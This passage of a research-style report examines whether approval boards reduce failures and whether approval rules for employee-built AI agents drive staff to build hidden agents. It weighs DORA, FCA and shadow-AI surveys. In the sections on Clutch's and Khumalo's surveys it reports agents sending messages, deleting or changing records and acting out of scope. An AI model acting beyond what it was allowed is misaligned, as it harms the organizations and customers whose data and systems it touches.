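| Approval rate | 92% | 92% |
| Failure rate among the 920 approved changes | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both boards produce the same approval and failure rates, even though the skilled board prevents more than half of the failures and the random one prevents almost none. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to examine the rejected changes and judge how many would have failed.

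A board that rejects no requests is more suspect, but it could still have some effect. Teams may take more care because they expect questions, or withdraw a weak request before the meeting. The board may also ask for another test and approve the request a week later, which counts as an approval.

Firms send major changes to a board because they are complex and risky, so the higher failure rate for these changes doesn't show that boards are ineffective either. A fair test would compare them with similar major changes that no board reviewed.

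Frequent failures may also lead to more approval boards, since DORA says that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Boards and failures would then go together in DORA's surveys even if boards did some good. DORA warns that adding approvals makes matters worse, but surveying people only once can't establish which came first. The finding about clear processes has the same problem, because people whose requests go through quickly may feel they understand the process better.

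DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. Large companies tend to have more approvals, but they also have old systems that depend on one another, and either could explain the difference.

Puppet and CircleCI surveyed more than 2,400 people and found that firms with the most traditional approvals were nine times more likely to have an inefficient process. Some of that difference was inevitable, because their definition of traditional approval included sign-off by several levels of management and their definition of efficiency included needing only one approval.

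The same survey shows why employees' confidence in a process is poor evidence that it works. Puppet and CircleCI divided firms into four groups by how much they relied on traditional approval and on automation. Staff at firms that relied heavily on both had the most faith in their process, but those firms had low success in making changes, on a measure that combined failure rate with release frequency. Firms with much automation and few traditional approvals had the greatest success but rated their process lower. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that a team making 500 changes a week feels that it fails often because even a 1% failure rate means about one failure a day.

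A randomized trial would give a much clearer answer. A company could randomly assign similar changes to a board or a colleague for review, then compare the failure rates. It would need about 1,100 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2%. A large bank could probably run such a trial, since the average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes in a year (Lambert, 2021, *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*).

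### What applies to employee-built agents

None of this research covered employee-built agents, so applying it to them requires some judgment. In particular, DORA recommends replacing the outside board with review by a teammate, supported by automated tests and monitoring, but an office worker often lacks the conditions this depends on.

| What DORA relies on | What a software team usually has | What the help-desk agent's builder may have |
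|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Another programmer who knows the code | A support colleague who knows the work but not how credentials or connectors behave |
| Automated tests | Tests that run after every change | Saved test cases, if someone wrote them and remembers to run them |
| Version control | A complete history, so the team can restore the last good version | A few earlier versions, or only the current one |
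| Monitoring | Alerts within minutes of a fault | Complaints from users and a log that may be incomplete |

DORA objects to boards partly because people far from a change may not understand its effects. But an outsider may understand some effects of an employee-built agent better than its builder does. For example, a security specialist is more likely than Dana's teammates to notice that everyone who uses the agent can read the fraud notes. A committee of senior managers probably wouldn't notice this. The research is therefore a reason not to send agents to a general board, but it doesn't justify excluding specialists.

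The failures DORA counted also differ from the worst agent failures. DORA counts changes that degrade a service and then need repair, such as an update that stops customers from paying. A leak of the fraud notes to Sam wouldn't count, because the service would keep working. Outside approval might prevent leaks even if it did nothing to prevent outages, but these surveys didn't test that.

Rollback is less effective for agents than for ordinary software. An administrator can restore yesterday's instructions in a few minutes but can't recall an email that has already reached a stranger. DORA's preference for fast release and fast repair suits agents whose mistakes staff can undo, but an agent that sends data outside the company needs more checking before launch.

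The warning about large batches probably applies almost unchanged to agents. If approval takes three weeks, a builder has a good reason to submit a new tool, a new knowledge source and wider sharing together. The reviewer then has to judge all three at once, and if the agent later causes a problem, it will be harder to tell which change was responsible. Quick approval of small changes would encourage builders to submit them separately.

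The FCA also found that most of the sampled firms didn't track changes that suppliers made to the systems the firms relied on. A review board for agents likewise can't veto a platform's switch to a new default model, so someone has to read the supplier's notices and rerun the saved tests.

Even professional developers may find DORA's alternative harder to maintain than it was in 2019, because AI has increased the number of changes that need review. The software vendor Faros AI collected activity data on 22,000 developers for its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. In its 2026 figures, the median time in review had risen by 441%, 31% more changes were going through without review, and incidents per change had more than tripled. Changes had also become larger, so these figures don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents.

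In DORA's 2025 survey, organizations that used more AI tended to have less stable software. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to a growing volume of changes without strong automated tests, version control and fast feedback. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Organizations where office workers build thousands of agents face similar growth in the number of changes, usually with fewer people able to review them.

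Several of DORA's other recommendations don't require the builder to know how to program. DORA advises against putting every change through the same process and suggests identifying high-risk changes early so they get more attention, much as the tiered rules for agents do. It also recommends building security controls into the platform instead of having people check for them by hand, which supports using settings such as the one that blocks sharing an agent that uses its builder's credentials.

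A clear process is the easiest of these to copy. The organization can tell Dana which changes need approval, what evidence to bring, who decides and how long the decision should take. DORA's survey can't prove that this would reduce failures, but it takes little effort. A builder who knows that a reviewer will ask about credentials can check that setting before submitting the agent.

DORA still sees a use for the CAB in coordinating teams and making decisions that involve business risk. A board for agents could do the same. It might notice that two departments' agents both edit the same customer records, or warn builders that IT plans to replace a database next month. It could also decide whether the company will let any agent email customers without a person's approval. These questions concern many agents at once, so the board wouldn't need to inspect every agent to answer them.

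## Whether approval rules drive staff to build out of sight

Reviewers can't find faults in an agent that nobody submits. If Dana expects to wait three weeks for approval, she might build the help-desk agent in a personal account or run it on her laptop without telling anyone. This is unsanctioned building, which means making or using agents without the approval or disclosure that the organization's rules require. Most research on it uses the broader terms "shadow IT" and "shadow AI", which cover any technology or AI tool that staff use without approval.

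The argument that approval rules backfire often combines three claims: unsanctioned building is common, approval rules cause it, and easier approval would reduce it. Surveys give good reason to think that employees often use AI tools without approval, though few cover agents. There is some evidence that people evade bans on AI, but also that restrictions stop people from using it. No published study appears to have counted employee-built agents before and after an employer introduced or relaxed an approval rule, so the claim about easier approval remains untested.

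### How common it is

The most direct figures on employee-built agents come from Clutch, which runs a directory of agencies for hire. It surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026 (Tilo, 2026, *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*). Of these, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those had succeeded. Among the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data. Nearly half (49%) said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email, and 42% said it had deleted or changed something it shouldn't have. Employers were encouraging 71% of the workers to build agents.

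Tilo doesn't explain how Clutch chose the workers, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Only 20% said their agents helped draft email or manage an inbox, yet 49% reported a wrongly sent email or message. Some agents may send messages as part of other work, but some respondents may have been describing a chatbot's bad draft. The most common use, at 83%, was writing, editing or summarizing, which an ordinary chatbot can do.

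Other sources suggest that far fewer people build agents. In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), only 13% of workers reported building AI automations, and less than 10% could say even roughly what an agent is. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), which draws on usage records instead of people's answers, found that 48% of employees at large organizations had used any AI tool at work and 18% used one weekly. Clutch's 64% is higher than LayerX's figure for any AI use, so Clutch's respondents were probably unusually keen on AI or counted simpler tools as agents. Clutch also has a reason to promote interest in AI, since *Winners, Losers, and the Real Impact of AI on Workers* (Hicklen, 2026), an article on an earlier Clutch survey, invites readers to compare AI agencies.

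Even if Clutch's figures are right, they measure building in general. The results Tilo reports don't separate agents an employer approved from agents nobody knew about.

Surveys about approval mostly concern AI tools such as chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study with 48,000 respondents. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), LexisNexis (2026) and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* report three more surveys. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) and an article by Lee for DigitalToday cover a survey by PagerDuty, which sells IT operations software.

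| Source | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis, citing a global study | Employees | Using AI in ways that break company policy | 44% |
| Okta | Employees | Using AI tools without approval | 52% |
| LexisNexis | Professionals | Using generative AI without formal approval | 53% |
| Journal of Accountancy, on a Cybernews survey | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools their company hadn't formally approved | 59% |
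| Lee, on the PagerDuty survey | Office workers | Using AI tools that weren't allowed for work | 66% |

A person can use a tool "without formal approval" at a company that has never required any. In LexisNexis's survey, 28% of respondents said their organization had no policy on generative AI. The PagerDuty question comes closer to measuring evasion, because Udinmwen describes people using tools they believed their employer prohibited.

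Kutch (2026), in *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*, reports a survey that asked executives about their employees. The research firm Centiment ran it for Zapier, which sells automation software with built-in controls. Between May 7 and 11, 2026, it surveyed 548 US directors, vice presidents and top executives at companies that have at least 500 employees and use AI in core business processes. The 79% combines the 52% who called workarounds widespread and the 27% who said they were concentrated in specific teams. KESQ (2026) republished the article in October, so its figure comes from the same survey.

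Kutch doesn't print the exact question, but says it was about whether employees bypass or work around governance processes "to deploy or modify AI-powered workflows faster". If the question used those words, it included a motive, and the answers can't show whether speed was the real reason. The 79% is the share of executives who think some employees do this, so it doesn't measure how many employees do.

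Executives may not know about unsanctioned agents, either. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used. But Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software vendor AvePoint, reports that 21.1% of organizations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity.

Software can count tools without asking anyone. Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and midsize companies. Reco sells software that finds and controls such tools. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that IT or security staff had approved only 20% of the AI tools Reco observed, compared with 79% of other outside applications.

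These figures count tools, not agents that employees built. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* says they include browser extensions and MCP servers. An extension that corrects grammar could count the same as an agent that can delete customer records. Lagonsin says the usage data came from 62 large enterprises, so it is unclear how Reco arrived at a number for smaller companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* calls that number an estimate.

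### Whether the rules cause it

Much unapproved use occurs in organizations that have no rule to evade. Kiteworks' *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Policy Controls* describes a 2026 poll of 3,400 professionals in security, auditing and related fields, in which 25% said their organization had no AI policy.

The best data on what employees do under different policies come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) analyzes a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accounting and customer support. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, only 6% of all the workers faced a ban, so most of this use probably broke no rule.

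Restrictions also keep some people from using AI tools. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), an earlier survey of 100,000 Danish workers, found that workers saw great potential in ChatGPT but that employer restrictions and required training often held them back. An approval rule can therefore lead some employees to hide their agents and discourage others from building one.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data-protection authority imposed in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with other European countries. After the ban began, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, more often. *Beyond Code* (2025)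 shows that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted the ban.

The ban disrupted work even for people who might have found a way around it. For two business days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization on GitHub were about half as likely to release a new version of their software, though their other activity didn't change significantly. *Beyond Code*, which used different data and measures, estimates that the ban immediately reduced productivity by 8.7%. It also notes that evasion would make the ban's measured effect look smaller.

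This is good evidence that a sudden ban leads some people to look for a way around it. But a search for VPNs doesn't prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and a national ban differs from an employer's approval rule. Italians couldn't apply to get ChatGPT approved, and they didn't risk their jobs by using a VPN at home, as an employee might by evading a company rule.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that banned generative AI. Some of them used it secretly to keep the productivity it gave them. One participant, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" when people seemed to use it responsibly. The interviews can't show how many employees share the motive for secret use, especially since AI may help these participants with tasks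 that other people find easy.

According to the available figures, evasion is not worse at large companies, which tend to have more approval rules. If those rules were the main cause, it generally should be.

| Source | Measure | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reco, 2025 | Unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees | 269 (11–50 employees) | 58 (5,000–10,000 employees) |
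| Kutch | Executives who report workarounds | 81–82% (500–4,999 employees) | 64% (5,000 or more) |
| Lee, on PagerDuty | Workers who used AI tools that weren't allowed | 60% (small and midsize) | 72% (1,500 or more) |

Reco attributes the high rate at small companies to a lack of security staff and, in another account of its 2025 data, to the absence of "bureaucratic approval processes". That would be evidence against the idea that approval rules cause most unsanctioned use. But the pattern may partly result from how Reco counts tools. At these rates, a company of 30 people would have about 8 unsanctioned tools and one of 7,500 would have 435. If Reco counts each product once per company, the rate will fall with company size because many employees at a large company use the same products.

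The PagerDuty result is also ambiguous, because workers can break a ban on tools only where one exists. Kutch suspects that executives at the largest companies see less of what their staff do. None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of approval rules.

Slow IT service is a more specific explanation for why staff build out of sight than the existence of approval rules. According to Canale and Soulis, older research on shadow IT shows that departments need tools faster than the IT department can provide them, and that people who get their own are rarely malicious. Usefulness matters too, since more than half of the workers in a survey reported by CIO Dive said they would ignore policy if an AI tool made their job easier.

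Zapier also surveyed 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees for another report, *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*. When governance slowed an AI project down, 45% of the practitioners put exceptions or temporary controls in place, 31% reduced the project's scope, and 19% paused work. Only 5% said delivery continued with unresolved risk.

Zapier interprets the 45% as teams finding ways around the process, but a manager may have formally granted an exception. The answers suggest that slow approval more often changes or delays a project than leads staff to hide it. This may not hold for office workers, who can build a small agent in an afternoon without a budget or a team that would notice the work.

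A strict rule may be a response to earlier trouble, as with approval boards in IT departments. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

### Whether easier approval would reduce it

In the Danish survey, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work where employers encouraged it and provided both tools and training, compared with about 40% where employers did none of these things. But Humlum and Vestergaard measured all use, so the difference doesn't show whether employees stopped using unapproved tools. An employee might use the company's chatbot for letters and a personal account for everything else.

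That mixture appears to be common. In the 48,000-person study, 70% of employees who regularly used AI for work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided, so at least some used both. According to Journal of Accountancy, approved tools often fail to meet employees' needs. A quick approval process wouldn't help Dana much if the only approved platform couldn't connect to the customer database.

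Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model of workplaces where employees bring their own AI tools. In the model, prohibition left nearly as much risk as the baseline approach. The result depends on how the model assumes people respond to a ban, which is the point in dispute. It also concerns prohibition, so it doesn't predict what would happen under a review that answers within two days.

Besides reducing the number of hidden agents, another reason for a quick review is that an organization can decide what to do with a system only if it knows the system exists. In a study of 27 unsanctioned systems, which Canale and Soulis cite, organizations that discovered them shut some down, replaced others, and kept some under the management of IT or the department that used them.

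However, approval doesn't make a tool safe. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 400 security decision-makers at large UK and US companies, paid for by the security vendor BlackFog. Among organizations that had experienced a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved. Approved tools may account for most use, so this doesn't show that they are riskier, but it does show that organizations need to do more than get staff to build in the open.

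### When evasion outweighs the benefit of review

Critics of approval rules argue that a review leads staff to build agents where nobody monitors the risk. An agent in a personal account gets no settings scan and leaves no log that the organization can read, and nobody can switch it off when its builder leaves. Brian Alvey, the chief technology officer of WordPress VIP, says in Zapier's report that if teams are avoiding a process, it is "too slow or too disconnected from reality".

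Supporters of review can reply that many builders will use a quick, clear process, and that the organization then learns which agents exist and can fix them. Some careless builders will also drop an idea when they have to explain it.

Which side is right depends on how much harm the review prevents in the agents it sees, how many builders hide their agents to avoid it, and how much more harm an agent does when hidden. Suppose 100 builders each make one agent, and each agent would cause one unit of harm without a review, for a total of 100 units. A review would halve the harm from the agents it sees, but hidden agents would do two units of harm each. If 20 builders hide their agents, the total is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 2 = 80 units, so the review still reduces harm. If 40 do, the total is 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 2 = 110 units, and the organization would have been better off without the review.

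If a review prevents a share *r* of the harm and a hidden agent does *k* times as much harm as a visible, unreviewed one, the review causes more harm than it prevents when the share of builders it drives away exceeds *r*/(*r* + *k* − 1).

| Harm from a hidden agent | Break-even if review prevents 25% of harm | Break-even if review prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a visible one | 100% of builders hide | 100% |
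| Twice as much | 20% | 33% |
| Five times as much | 6% | 11% |

Nobody has measured these quantities for employee-built agents, but the calculation clarifies the argument. Only builders who hide their agents because of the review count against the review. The 44–66% of workers who admit to using AI tools without approval include many who would have done so without a review, so those figures can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

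It isn't obvious that a hidden agent does more harm, either. If Dana built hers in a personal account, it would probably have no live connection to the customer database, so it couldn't change records there. But she might paste customer data into it, which would give the data to an outside company. An agent running on her work laptop could be more dangerous because it can act with all of her access rights, as Canale and Soulis warn.

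A review that prevents little harm is the hardest to defend, because only a few builders need to evade it to cancel the benefit. Making a review faster by skipping the useful checks could therefore leave an organization no better off, even if more builders submit their agents.

### Why encouragement and errors can go together

Clutch's results don't fully support either side's argument. Employers mostly encourage this workforce to build agents, yet 95% of the builders reported at least one problem with theirs. That figure should be lower if hiding were the main source of harm. The rates of serious errors, 49% and 42%, should also be lower if encouragement brought agents under effective review.

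One explanation is that encouragement and review are separate decisions. An employer can encourage everyone to build agents and either require approval or not check the agents at all. Tilo's account doesn't compare error rates for reviewed and unreviewed agents, or for encouraged and discouraged builders. The workers who were encouraged may not be the ones whose agents made mistakes.

The error figures also count people who have ever had a problem, not how often agents fail. An agent that sends something wrong in one run out of 300 has about a 49% chance of doing so at least once in 200 runs. Encouraging people to use agents more would therefore raise the number who report errors, even if each run became safer.

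A survey of organizations has the same limitation, since it covered agents in general, not only those that employees build. Khumalo (2026), in *Two Thirds of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, gives more detail on the 65% figure from Mascellino's article. The security vendor Cequence sponsored the survey of 202 technology and security leaders. In it, 29% said an agent's behavior had caused measurable harm to the organization.

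### How to tell displacement from growth

An organization that finds more hidden agents after introducing a review might have seen an increase without it, because agent building is growing quickly. Microsoft says more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with low-code or no-code tools.

A comparison group can separate the two. Suppose two similar departments each start with 100 registered agents and 50 hidden ones, and only one introduces a review. A year later, the one without a review has 140 registered agents and 70 hidden ones. The table shows four possible results for the department with the review.

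| Registered agents | Hidden agents | Most likely effect of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70 | No effect on where people build |
| 100 | 110 | About 40 agents moved out of sight |
| 100 | 70 | Staff didn't build about 40 agents |
| 170 | 40 | About 30 agents came into view |

Without the comparison, the first row's rise from 50 to 70 hidden agents would look like displacement. Counting only registered agents would also mislead, because the second and third rows would look the same even though one is much more worrying.

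Hidden agents are difficult to count. Canale and Soulis built a free program that scans Windows computers every hour for signs of agents, such as connections to a language-model provider. They tested it on one workstation with 12 agents built for the test, and it detected every one in most of the runs. In a separate test, a scan caught an intermittently active agent about a third of the time. Repeated scans should find many of these, but the program misses very short-lived agents and can't detect those that run in the cloud.

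If such gaps stay the same, the trend will still be roughly right, but it could be badly wrong if a review changes where people build. If builders moved from work laptops to personal cloud accounts, the scanner would report fewer hidden agents while the real number stayed the same or rose.

The organization could therefore add an anonymous survey, with a promise not to punish anyone for their answers. It should ask whether people have built an agent that uses company data, whether they submitted it for review and, if not, why. The survey should distinguish people who didn't know the rule from those who expected a long wait, feared rejection or couldn't do the job with an approved tool, because a faster review would mainly help those who expected a long wait. Even an anonymous survey may undercount these agents, since 61% of employees in the 48,000-person study had avoided revealing when they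 used AI.

The most direct way to test the effects of easier approval would be to promise randomly chosen departments an answer within two days and leave the others with the usual process, keeping the checks the same. The organization would then compare the number of hidden agents, the number of registered agents and the harmful errors per agent in the two groups. It could also follow up on withdrawn requests to see whether the builders dropped the idea or built the agent somewhere else.
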